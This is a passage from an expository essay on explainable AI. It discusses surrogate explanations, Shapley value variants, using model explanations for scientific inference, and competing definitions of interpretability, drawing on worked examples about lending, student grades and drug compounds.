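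Elimination comes closest to what people want from an explanation, because it concerns the features and not just the outputs. But Sullivan's version tests only the features that an explanation leaves out, so an explanation that includes everything passes automatically. The invented surrogate for the court's system includes both age and group, so it passes elimination. It also passes map on every person in the records, yet it is wrong about group. Sullivan's stated ideal, the smallest set of features that determines the decision, would exclude the surrogate. The rule needs a second clause requiring that each feature the explanation includes makes a difference when someone changes it.

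It is also unclear what "removing" a feature means in practice. A network needs a value for every input, and setting a debt to zero is a different experiment from setting it to the average. Sullivan knew of no experiment that implements elimination, but she cites evidence that popular methods wouldn't pass the elimination test reliably. Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values from game theory) both gave explanations that hid the most important feature.

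### Does XAI have norms for distortion?

Physicists can explain why the gas law's distortion is harmless under some conditions and not others. If they add terms for the interactions between molecules, those terms contribute almost nothing at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure the terms matter and physicists switch to another equation, as people who use the law generally know.

A surrogate can come with the same kind of guarantee. In the interest example, if neither input moves by more than r, the error is at most r². The bank could tell the applicant that its explanation is accurate to within £9 for changes of up to £3,000 in her debt and 0.3 percentage points in her rate. Nobody has a formula for the error of a surrogate for a real network, but the bank can run the network on many inputs in the stated range and report the largest error it finds. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested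 showing users an estimate of how well the surrogate fits its samples. That estimate is itself uncertain because LIME samples at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

So researchers can test an explanation, but they have no agreed standards for judging the result. In 2019 Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that XAI researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where they held. Five years later Sullivan still described the ideals and rules as the part of her framework that most needed new work. Oh (2024), who defends surrogates in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, proposes "bounded factivity", the principle that an explanation may be approximate as long as it is true within limits that its makers acknowledge and test. Oh admits that the principle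 doesn't yet come with measurable criteria, so a bank couldn't use it to decide whether £9 is close enough.

Oh also argues that critics apply a double standard, because a surrogate simplifies a network just as a readable model simplifies the world, and we accept readable models. This argument works if the question is about borrowers, but not if the question is why the bank refused someone, because only the surrogate can be wrong about that. Oh's main example has a similar limit. Researchers studying type 2 diabetes used explanations of a network to form hypotheses about pancreatic tissue, which they then tested by measuring the tissue. A hypothesis supported by those measurements stands even if the explanation was wrong about the network.

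Even when its error is known, an explanation can mislead through what it selects. Some methods state what would have changed a decision. Their defenders say these statements can't be false, because they come from running the model itself. Sullivan replies that someone still has to choose which statements to present. An applicant who scores 38 under the points rule would have passed with £1,000 less debt or £2,000 more income, and she probably wants to hear whichever change is easier for her.

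The person choosing how to set up an explanation may have interests of their own. In *When Explanations Deceive*, Tekkesinoglu (2026) distinguishes intentional deception from unintentional deception, which can come from a method's limits or its users' biases. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people's tendency to overtrust explanations leaves them vulnerable even to output that follows good XAI practice. In the interest example, a lender that wants to avoid discussing its rates can report that debt counts twice as much as the rate. A lender that wants to play down the debt can measure it in thousands of pounds, which makes the rate rank higher. Both charts describe the black box correctly. To rule this out, a standard would have to specify the units, the kind of change and the range before anyone sees the results.

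## Can an explanation of a model also teach us about the world?

The network that predicted deaths from pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of low risk. In the hospitals' records, patients with asthma were more likely to survive, but only because of the treatment they got. An explanation method can directly show only what the network relied on. We would need more evidence to show that asthma is associated with survival among patients in general, and a different kind of evidence to show how asthma itself affects a patient.

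Scientists often want to use models to learn about the world. In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) mention studies that use explanation methods to find which features predict crop yields, personality traits or seasonal rainfall. Researchers generally know that these methods only describe their models, but they often write as though the effects they find also hold for crops or people. Physicists have similar hopes. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) expect that interpreting models will lead to new hypotheses and even new concepts.

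### Auditing a model and learning from it

Freiesleben, Molnar, Gunnar König and Alvaro Tejero-Cantero think much of the confusion comes from mixing up model audits with scientific inference. In a model audit, someone examines a model to learn about the model itself, for instance to find bugs or check that it obeys the law, whereas in scientific inference they examine it to learn about the thing it models.

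An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against correct answers or a legal standard she already has. A scientist who wants to learn from a model has to trust it, because she is looking for something she doesn't already know. They also need different inputs. An auditor may run the bank's network on a 20-year-old who has spent thirty years in his present job, to see how it handles impossible inputs. A scientist can't learn anything about borrowers from this, since no such borrower exists. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend several rounds of auditing and improvement before anyone draws scientific conclusions from a model.

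Published work often leaves the aim of an explanation unclear. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022) reviewed nine papers that try to match states inside neural networks to concepts people understand, and couldn't tell whether the goal was to understand the model or to give explanations that people could act on where the model is used.

### Models with and without meaningful parts

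In many traditional scientific models, every variable, relation and parameter represents something in the phenomenon being modeled. Freiesleben and colleagues call such models elementwise representational. Newton's model of two bodies, for example, has terms for the masses, the distance between them and the force.

Their main example is a researcher called Laura, who wants to know how students' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. She has data on 395 students at two Portuguese schools, with grades from 0 to 20. She starts with a straight line:

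predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The average Portuguese grade is 12.55, so 10.46 is the predicted maths grade of a student who is average in Portuguese. The 0.77 means that each extra point in Portuguese goes with about three quarters of a point in maths. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 10.05 to 10.88 for the predicted grade and 0.63 to 0.91 for the slope, provided that the relation is a straight line and the errors behave as Laura assumes.

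Laura then trains a neural network on all the features in the data, such as absences, study time and parents' education. The mean squared error on students held back from training falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error shrinks from 4 grade points to about 3. (This doesn't show that networks predict better than straight lines, because her line used only one feature.) But she can no longer learn anything by reading the parameters. A large weight in the first layer might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights.

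The network as a whole may still represent students' grades. Freiesleben and colleagues call this holistic representationality, and it is close to Duede's view that a network's capacity to represent is largely global. They think looking for meaning in single units is hopeless, partly because some training methods discourage single units from carrying meaning. Dropout, for example, switches off units at random during training so that the network can't depend heavily on any one of them. Researchers have had more success with directions than with single units, but Laura doesn't need either, because her method uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

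Freiesleben and colleagues would like science to stick to models with meaningful parts, but they think many phenomena are too complex or too little known for anyone to build an accurate model of this kind. They also point out that models with and without meaningful parts differ in degree. Physicists, for example, still argue about what the wave function in quantum mechanics stands for.

### Five steps from a model to an answer

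Laura should start with a question about students and work out what to calculate from the network to answer it, rather than explain the network first and then ask what the explanation shows about students. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a calculation a property descriptor and build one in five steps.

The first step is to make the question precise. "How do language skills relate to maths skills?" becomes "What is the average maths grade of students with a given Portuguese grade?" In symbols, with Y for the maths grade and Xₚ for the Portuguese grade, Laura wants

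Q = E[Y | Xₚ]

The second step is to check whether a perfect model would be enough to answer the question. The optimal predictor, m, is the function with the smallest expected error, and its output depends on how training penalises errors. If the penalty is the squared error, m gives the average outcome for people with a particular set of features. If it is the absolute error, m gives the median. If training only counts whether each classification is right or wrong, m gives the most likely class, so a bank that trained its network this way couldn't use the output to estimate how likely a default is.

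Laura trained her network on squared error. At best, then, it gives the average maths grade of students who share all their features, whereas she wants the average for students who share only a Portuguese grade. She can get it by averaging over everything else:

Q = E[m(X) | Xₚ]

To do this she has to know how the other features are distributed among students with that Portuguese grade. An invented school shows why. Half of its students get 10 in Portuguese and half get 15. Maths grades depend only on studying, and average 9 for those who study little and 13 for those who study a lot. Three quarters of the students with 10 in Portuguese study little, but only a quarter of those with 15 do. The averages are therefore

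at 10 in Portuguese: 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 13 = 10

at 15 in Portuguese: 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 13 = 12

Half of the students in the school study little. If Laura used that overall split for both groups, she would get 11 each time and wrongly conclude that the two grades are unrelated.

In the third step, Laura puts her trained network in place of the optimal predictor. The calculation has to be continuous, which means that a small change in the model makes only a small change in the answer. If her network is close to optimal, her answer will then be close to the truth. For her question the descriptor is a curve that shows the network's average prediction at each Portuguese grade. (Statisticians call it a conditional partial dependence plot.)

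The fourth step is to estimate the curve from the students she has. She averages the network's predictions over everyone with the same Portuguese grade. Because some grades are rare, she also adds six copies of the data, with the Portuguese grades moved up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. She thinks this is realistic because students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. This is still a judgement, and moving a student from 12 to 15 without changing her study time or absences is quite a large change. The curve rises mainly between 8 and 17.

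The last step is to estimate how far the curve could be wrong, since the network isn't the optimal predictor and Laura has only a limited number of students to average over. She resamples the data and retrains the network to see how much the curve varies, and most of the variation comes from the network. The confidence intervals are narrow for Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17 and wide outside that range. Very few students scored below 8, so the flatter curve there is weak evidence that language skills stop mattering.

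Even between 8 and 17, the intervals depend on the untestable assumption that the training method would find the optimal predictor on average if Laura could repeat it on many datasets. If the method always errs in the same direction, the retrained networks will give similar results that are all wrong. Resampling can also make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

Laura could have answered her question without a network, by averaging the students' actual maths grades. Freiesleben and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They recommend using a model when features are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future. A bank is often in this position, since it knows the incomes of all its current borrowers but must wait years to learn who repays. The method is harder to apply to images, because scientists ask about things like tumours or dogs, while the network's features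 are pixels.

### Association and cause

Laura's curve describes students as they are. In the invented school, students with 15 in Portuguese average two points more in maths than students with 10. If the school offered tutoring that raised Portuguese grades without changing how much anyone studies, maths grades would stay the same.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates three kinds of question, which Holmberg and colleagues phrase as "What if I see?", "What if I do?" and "What if I had done?" Laura asks the first kind if she wants to know what maths grade to expect from a student with a 15 in Portuguese. She asks the second if she wants to know whether tutoring would improve maths grades, and the third if she wants to know whether a particular student who isn't a native speaker would have done better with tutoring as a child. A network trained on observations can generally be used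 to answer only the first kind, and an accurate explanation of the network has the same limit.

A predictive model can sometimes help answer causal questions if researchers already know enough about the causes. In the invented school, the calculation that gave 11 for both groups is the right one for the tutoring question, because tutoring wouldn't change how many students study a little or a lot. This calculation works because studying is the only common cause of the two grades and the model includes it. Laura would need another source for that knowledge, since she can't learn from the network which features are causes.

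### Shapley values

Feature attributions raise the same problem about how to treat the other features. Shapley values, a popular kind of attribution, are based on a method Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among cooperating players. In XAI, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

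Imagine learning an applicant's features one at a time. Let v(S) be the output we expect from the model when we know only the features in the set S. When we learn another feature, i, the expected output changes, and that change is the feature's contribution. The contribution can depend on what we already knew, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [ v(Sᴿ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᴿ) ]

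The sum runs over every order R of the n features, and Sᴿ is the set of features that come before i in that order. Ten features can be put in more than 3.6 million orders, so programs often estimate the average from a sample of orders.

The formula doesn't specify what to assume about the features we don't know yet. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two answers. Interventional Shapley values break the link between known and unknown features, so knowing someone's income doesn't affect what we assume about her debt. Conditional Shapley values, which the paper calls observational, keep the link, so we assume she has the debt that people with her income tend to have.

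Suppose a model's output is f = x₁, where x₁ is the income an applicant enters on a form. A second feature, x₂, is the income her employer enters, which has always equaled x₁. Both are measured relative to the average, so their mean is 0, and both are 1 for this applicant.

| Features we know | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
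| Both | 1 | 1 |

With interventional values, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the attribution is (1, 0). With conditional values, whichever feature comes first adds 1 and the second adds nothing, because the value of one feature determines the value of the other. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5).

The interventional result shows an auditor which inputs the model uses. Changing only the employer's figure would not change the output. The conditional result measures how informative each figure is about the output among real applicants, which is the same for both figures.

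Two other models, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, would give the same outputs for every past applicant. Their interventional attributions are (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), but the conditional attribution is (0.5, 0.5) for all three models. Because the conditional attribution doesn't depend on which of these models the bank trained, it is more useful for studying borrowers, but it can't show which box on the form the model uses.

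### True to the model or true to the data

Critics have objected to both versions. Interventional values require running the model on combinations that never occur, such as an applicant whose two income figures differ. Conditional values can give credit to features that the model ignores. This violates the Dummy axiom, which requires that a feature that never affects the output get zero credit. Chen and colleagues argue that interventional values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and neither version is better in general.

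They show the difference with a linear model that predicts whether people will die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The model doesn't use body mass index, so that feature has an interventional value of zero, but its conditional value isn't zero because it is correlated with features the model does use. An auditor could also use conditional values to check a model from which a bank has removed a sensitive feature. A high conditional value for that feature suggests that other features are acting as a proxy for it.

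For a refused applicant, Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model. They trained a model on data from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict whether borrowers would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That is unsurprising, because in a linear model with weights βᵢ and averages μᵢ, the interventional value is

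φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

This is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its average, so the test favors a method that calculates it. The test also concerns only the predicted risk, and changing those features might not improve the applicant's ability to repay.

Biologists, by contrast, want to learn about the underlying biology rather than the particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of the measurements for 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because a gene that the model had dropped could still get credit under conditional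 values.

Changing the model gave a similar benefit. An Elastic Net, another kind of linear model, spreads its weights over correlated features, and its interventional values also identified more of the right genes. Fitting it took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours.

The phrase "true to the data" is a slight overstatement. Conditional values divide up the model's output, including any mistakes the model makes. If two genes are always active together but only one affects the drug response, each gets half the credit. This split is sensible for a biologist choosing which genes to test next, but it is a wrong estimate of either gene's effect.

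### Testing what an explanation suggests

In *Desde la caja negra a la comprensión* (2026), García Carrillo proposes using XAI to guide research. An explanation method identifies the input features that mattered to a model, and scientists then use theory to decide what further evidence to collect about them. Under this proposal, the new evidence reduces what Sullivan calls link uncertainty and provides the justification for claims about the world.

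In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) distinguish a narrow sense of XAI, which is about how models work, from a broad sense that includes finding out what in the world makes a model succeed. For instance, when particle physicists removed certain physical information from a network's data, its performance collapsed. They learned that the network had been using that information, but not how. Boge and Mosig think that XAI in the broad sense can help scientists explain phenomena if they combine its results with what they already know to form a hypothesis that makes testable predictions.

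Boge and Mosig compare untested explanations with "just so stories" in biology, in which someone invents a purpose for every trait of an animal. An ingenious person can always think of one, so finding one proves little. Boge and Mosig therefore want evidence that one hypothesis predicts and its rivals don't. For example, when Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, a vital force in living things could explain the motion. He then saw particles of lifeless material do the same, which a vital force couldn't explain.

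To measure this, they borrow a formula for explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. For a hypothesis H and new evidence e, given what we already know,

power = ( P(H | e) − P(H | not e) ) / ( P(H | e) + P(H | not e) )

It is 1 if the hypothesis fully explains the evidence, −1 if it would fully explain the evidence being absent, and 0 if it makes no difference.

Re-examining the original data usually isn't enough to learn about the world from an explanation of a model. Boge and Mosig describe a network that sorted tissue images by whether they contained tumours, and an activation map that highlighted the regions it relied on. The map might have marked tumours or just bright pixels, so the researchers stained the tissue to show where the tumours were, and the results agreed with the map. Boge and Mosig accept that this test taught the researchers about the network and not about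 cancer. In another study, heatmaps showed a network using mucus-rich regions to identify a particular kind of tumour. This agreed with biologists' existing knowledge of how that kind of tumour was connected with mucus, but didn't test it.

Their best case comes from pharmacology. Some compounds act on two targets in the body, and chemists want to know which features of a molecule cause this. Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath trained models called random forests, which combine many decision trees, to tell such compounds from those that act on only one target. Earlier work had found that a model trained on one pair of targets did little better than guessing on another, so they looked for features that mattered to particular pairs. They used Shapley values to find the atoms and bonds that contributed most to a prediction of "two targets", and marked them on diagrams of the molecules. In several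 compounds, the marked atoms formed caffeine.

This suggested that the caffeine part of a molecule causes it to act on two targets, which is a claim about chemistry, not random forests. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which a different class of compounds containing caffeine acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left is that acting on two targets is connected with caffeine.

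The 2008 study is good evidence that the connection isn't limited to one dataset, but much weaker evidence that caffeine is the cause. Feldmann's data also included a few compounds that contain caffeine but act on only one target, so caffeine isn't enough by itself. The models got almost all of these compounds wrong. The compounds in the 2008 study were caffeine with another chemical group attached. Perhaps the attached groups make the compounds act on more than one target, and caffeine turns up so often because chemists like to start from it.

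Suppose we think the two hypotheses are equally likely, and each gives a 90 per cent chance of finding another class of caffeine compounds that act on both targets. The probability of the caffeine hypothesis then stays at 50 per cent whether or not we find one, so its explanatory power for this evidence is 0. Now suppose a chemist replaces the caffeine in such a compound but keeps the attached group. If the caffeine hypothesis gives a 90 per cent chance that the compound stops acting on both targets, and the rival gives 10 per cent, its explanatory power for that result is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Boge and Mosig suggest altering the caffeine in this way where the chemistry allows it, or otherwise comparing many varied compounds with and without caffeine.

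## What do researchers mean when they call a system interpretable?

A bank that calls its lending model interpretable might mean that its staff can work out an applicant's score by hand, or that its refusal letters are easy to follow even if nobody at the bank can follow the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that machine-learning papers often called models interpretable but seldom defined the word. After surveying the literature, he concluded that researchers did not share even an unwritten definition, and he asked them to state which one they meant whenever they called something interpretable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined.

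### Definitions about the model

Lipton uses "transparency" for some sense of understanding how a model works, and he divides it into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole of it at once. Lipton also gives a more practical definition, that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. A model can meet the second definition without meeting the first. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions on each path has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings. A clerk can score one applicant in ten steps, but she can't keep the whole tree in her head. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* keeps its decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, which reduces both the steps and the endings. A tree with at most four questions on each path has at most 16 endings.

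Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human cognition is so limited that people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since at five seconds a step, ten steps take less than a minute and 10,000 take about fourteen hours.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, such as "subtract two points for every £1,000 of debt". Lipton warns that the numbers in a simple model can look more meaningful than they are, because they depend on which other inputs the modeller included. Suppose vaccination halves everyone's risk of flu, from 20 to 10 per cent for old people and from 4 to 2 per cent for young people. The two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of the old but only 20 per cent of the young get vaccinated. Then 8.4 per cent of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 7.2 per cent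 of the unvaccinated. A model whose only input is vaccination will link it to higher risk. If the modeller adds age as an input, the model will link vaccination to lower risk.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process. For a linear model, researchers can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even on a new dataset. They can't guarantee that the methods used to train deep networks will work on a new problem. Such a guarantee is useful to an engineer who has to retrain a model every month, but it won't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected her.

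Lipton thinks the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on the definition of interpretability. The claim is true of algorithmic transparency. But nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and to predict as well as a network, a linear model often needs inputs that engineers have processed so heavily that they mean little to anyone. Networks usually take inputs that people recognise. Lipton counts this in favour of networks' decomposability, which seems generous, because his definition also requires the calculations to make sense.

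*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, borrows Lipton's three terms but ranks them, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't imply this. For example, a bank might use a points rule that adds up three numbers a data company supplies under the names "factor A", "factor B" and "factor C". The rule is simulatable in Lipton's practical sense because anyone can do the sum, even though nobody at the bank knows what it means. It isn't simulatable under the survey's ranking, because the survey requires a person to be able to reason about the model as a whole.

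Cynthia Rudin, who objects to explaining black boxes with surrogates, thinks no single definition of interpretability can fit every subject. She calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained to make it useful to someone or to reflect knowledge of the subject. For example, a lender might require that missing more payments never raises an applicant's score. A model with thousands of parameters could satisfy this rule, so it could be interpretable in Rudin's sense without being simulatable. The rule is worth having, but it only rules out one kind of absurd decision, and an applicant can't learn from it how the model reached her score.

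The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes a different set of three levels, which covers the computer as well as the model. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual machine and data. Suppose the bank's file of debts shifts by a row, so that the bank uses the next person's debt for every applicant. The points rule is still readable and the code is correct, but neither explains why the bank refused a woman with no debts, so someone has to examine the run. None of Lipton's three kinds of transparency would reveal the fault, because they concern the model and its training.

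### Definitions about the explanation

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies "interpretable" to explanations and explicitly not to systems. An explanation is interpretable if the person affected by a decision can understand it. Zerilli distinguishes interpretability from completeness (covering everything that goes on in the system) and from realism (being faithful to how the system computes its output).

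Zerilli uses three terms for how well people can understand a system. Every computer system is tractable, because its calculations are exactly specified. An intelligible system, such as a long list of rules, is one that a person can inspect bit by bit but not all at once. A fathomable system is one that a person can grasp all at once, which Lipton would call simulatable. Zerilli classes deep networks as only tractable, along with human beings. The boundary of the intelligible group is unclear, because he says that a model stays intelligible as long as it is linear but also includes random forests, which aren't linear.

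Zerilli defends XAI methods that favour interpretability over completeness. When judges and officials explain a decision, they usually mention what somebody believed and wanted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that this way of talking also works for chess computers. A person can assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst, without studying its circuits. The computer will probably choose one of the top few. Zerilli argues that an explanation of roughly this form is often enough for judging whether a decision was justified, if it also tracks how the system behaves.

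Under this definition, an explanation can be interpretable but false. This is an advantage of Zerilli's terminology, because a bank can't claim that its letters are accurate just because customers find them clear.

### Interpretable to whom?

Many researchers define interpretability in terms of what a person can understand. The computer scientist Tim Miller defines it as the degree to which someone can understand the cause of a decision. Zhou and Danks argue that there are several kinds of intelligibility, depending on the person's purpose. An engineer who has to repair a system needs to know different things from someone whose loan application it rejected.

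Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretability by what an observer can get from a model, data or an explanation. Explainability is the ability to put together an account for someone else and communicate it. Zhong lists five capacities that an AI system may offer, and the bank could have trouble with any of them. Its analysts may not know exactly what the "debt" column includes (interpretability of data) or how the network uses it (interpretability of the model). They may have no suitable method for extracting information from the trained network (post-hoc interpretability). They may be unable to turn what they find into an account of this refusal for this applicant (explainability of the result). And the applicant may read "debt" in the letter as her credit card balance when it includes her student loan (interpretability of the explanation).

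The list helps identify where communication broke down. Zhong says that the definitions aren't measurement scales, and that having all five capacities doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation.

Fleisher defines all the main concepts in terms of understanding. A model is interpretable, or equivalently transparent, for a stakeholder if she can understand it well enough. It is explainable for her if it comes with a method whose output enables her to understand why it made its decision. These definitions cover several kinds of opacity, since someone may be unable to understand a system because its owner keeps it secret, because she lacks technical training, or because it is too complicated even for its developers.

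"Can understand" is ambiguous, though. An applicant could understand the bank's points rule if she saw it, but the bank hasn't shown it to her. Fleisher counts secrecy as a source of opacity, so he presumably means what she can understand with the access she has. On that reading, the rule isn't interpretable for her, however simple it is.

Defining interpretability as understandability doesn't explain much without an account of understanding. Fleisher offers a sufficient condition: someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. An applicant who can work out from the letter what would have happened with £1,000 less debt meets this condition better than one who can only repeat the letter. Understanding comes in degrees, so someone still has to decide how much of it interpretability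 requires.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, also start from understanding, but treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as one concept. They show that existing definitions differ widely. Some computer scientists want to describe a system's internals in a way that people can understand, while others want to extract knowledge about relationships in the data or relationships the model has learned. Someone who learns from the bank's network that default rises with debt has extracted such knowledge without describing the network's internals. Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability may be about understanding a thing in the way people understand a city's transport system, which involves answering many kinds of question, not only why-questions. They accept that this approach may not produce a unified picture.

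Speith and colleagues (2024) think uncertainty about what it means to understand an AI system is holding XAI back. If they are right, these definitions have moved the difficulty from "interpretability" to "understanding." That may still be progress, because philosophers have worked on understanding for longer, and abilities such as answering what-if questions are easier to check than interpretability in the abstract.

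### Interpreting as something people do

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable. One account of explanation they use is the philosopher Carl Hempel's, that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. When a network classifies an image, they take the laws to be a full list of the network's weights and connections, and the facts to be the image's pixel values. The classification follows by arithmetic. The list may be enormous, but they hold that a complicated explanation is still an explanation.

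A complicated explanation needs interpretation. As Beisbart and Räz summarise the proposal, interpreting an explanation means making it more understandable by relating it to another one. For the applicant who scored 38, the full explanation is 20 + 50 − (2 × 16) = 38, which is below the pass mark of 40. A clerk who works out from this sum that the applicant owes £1,000 too much has interpreted the explanation, because the result is easier to understand.

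In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez disputes the claim that networks are already explainable. If "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then the claim is trivial. If it means a true description that somebody can give, Páez thinks the claim is false. One of his reasons is that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, because many settings of the weights would predict equally well. But that only shows that the training data don't determine the weights, and a bank that runs a network has the weights on its computer and can print them.

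Páez's point about laws is stronger. Hempel required laws to be general, so a list of one network's weights isn't a law, because it describes only one object. Páez thinks statistical laws don't help either. If a network nearly always recognises cats, we can expect it to recognise this cat, but we haven't learned how it did. Yunus Prasetya raised a different problem, using Philip Kitcher's account, on which a good explanation unifies different phenomena. Prasetya argues that on this account, complexity does affect whether something is explainable. Erasmus and Brunet have replied to him.

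None of this challenges the definition of interpretation itself, but Beisbart and Räz do. They argue that computer scientists who try to interpret a network usually want to understand it, and don't already have an explanation that they want to make clearer. Whether this objection is right depends on whether a list of weights counts as an explanation. The answer matters little for the bank, because applicants can't use the list either way, even though it is accurate.

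Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" and judges understanding by what people can do with a system. They might predict what it would do in a different case, repair it, or game it. Lipton describes how people game credit scores. FICO, an American company that produces the scores, gives interpretability as a reason for using a simple statistical model. One input is a person's debt ratio, the share of her available credit that she has used. Someone who owes £2,000 on a card with a £4,000 limit can halve her ratio by getting the limit raised to £8,000, without paying anything back. By Páez's standard, she understands the system. She is no more able to repay her debts than before, so if enough people do the same, the score becomes a worse guide to who will repay.

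### Understanding the whole system

People can learn to raise their scores without knowing how the scoring system works. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that purposes such as safety require knowing how a system works, and that XAI mostly neglects this. They describe current research as "divide and conquer" because researchers look for a method to suit each audience's question and situation. LIME can show which features mattered to one decision, and other methods can show what would have changed it, but combining such answers doesn't reveal how the parts of a system work together.

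Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't led anyone to expect this. An attribution method could have highlighted the label, which would show that it mattered but not why CLIP relied on it. By studying the inside of the network, researchers found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it. This finding explained the mistake and allowed them to predict others like it. An airport would want to know about such neurons before using a similar system to scan luggage.

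Kästner and Crook therefore want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by identifying parts, working out what each one does and checking by intervening. They call the result a holistic explanation. It differs from what XAI researchers call a global explanation, which only has to concern the model in general. Laura's curve of average predicted maths grades is global because it covers all the students, but it doesn't show how her network produces a prediction.

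The CLIP case shows that knowing something about a network's organisation can reveal a danger that tests missed. Finding one group of neurons was enough, so the case doesn't show that anybody needs to know the whole organisation. Kästner and Crook concede that a full investigation may take far more time and labour.

### Can we do without the word?

Lipton thinks people demand interpretability when the usual measures of accuracy leave out something they care about, such as whether they can trust a model, whether it will work in new conditions, or whether it treats people fairly. According to Beisbart and Räz, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that we can describe each of these aims without mentioning interpretability, so we should pursue them directly. For example, a bank doesn't need to define interpretability to check for discrimination by comparing its refusal rates for men and women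 with similar incomes and debts, or to find out whether its network works in another town by trying it there.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar view of medical AI. Grote considers opacity a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it was developed on, or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability may be valuable in itself, or may be worth pursuing in general because, like money, it is useful for so many ends. The comparison with money assumes that one thing serves all these ends, but Lipton's distinctions count against that. An applicant who wants to appeal a decision can't use a proof that training will converge, and a clear letter explaining the decision doesn't help an engineer retrain the model.

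A weakness of Krishnan's proposal is that people can only test for problems they have thought of. The developers of the newsgroup classifier could have tested whether it relied on the word "Posting", but only if they had a reason to suspect it. LIME revealed the problem without their having to guess. That is a good reason to use such methods, but not to insist on a single definition of interpretability, since finding the problem didn't require one.

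### Synonyms and opposites

Researchers also disagree about how "interpretability" relates to "explainability". Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some authors think a model has to be interpretable before it can be explainable, others think an explainable model is automatically interpretable but not the reverse, and a third group uses the words interchangeably.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin treats interpretability and explainability almost as opposites. She contrasts work on the interpretability of models with work on the explainability of black boxes, and worries that the explainability work is displacing the interpretability work. In the survey that ranks Lipton's terms, as *NEWRON* (2021) summarises it, interpretability is a passive feature of a model, whereas explainability is active and includes whatever someone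 does to bring out the model's workings. Erasmus and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, in which the explanation comes first and interpreting is the activity.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems, ten in industry and five at universities, what they took "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean. Ten of the 15 said interpretability refers to understanding the model itself, including its internals, whatever its output in a particular case. Ten also connected explainability with explaining an output, regardless of how the model works inside. Seven said the two words were interchangeable.

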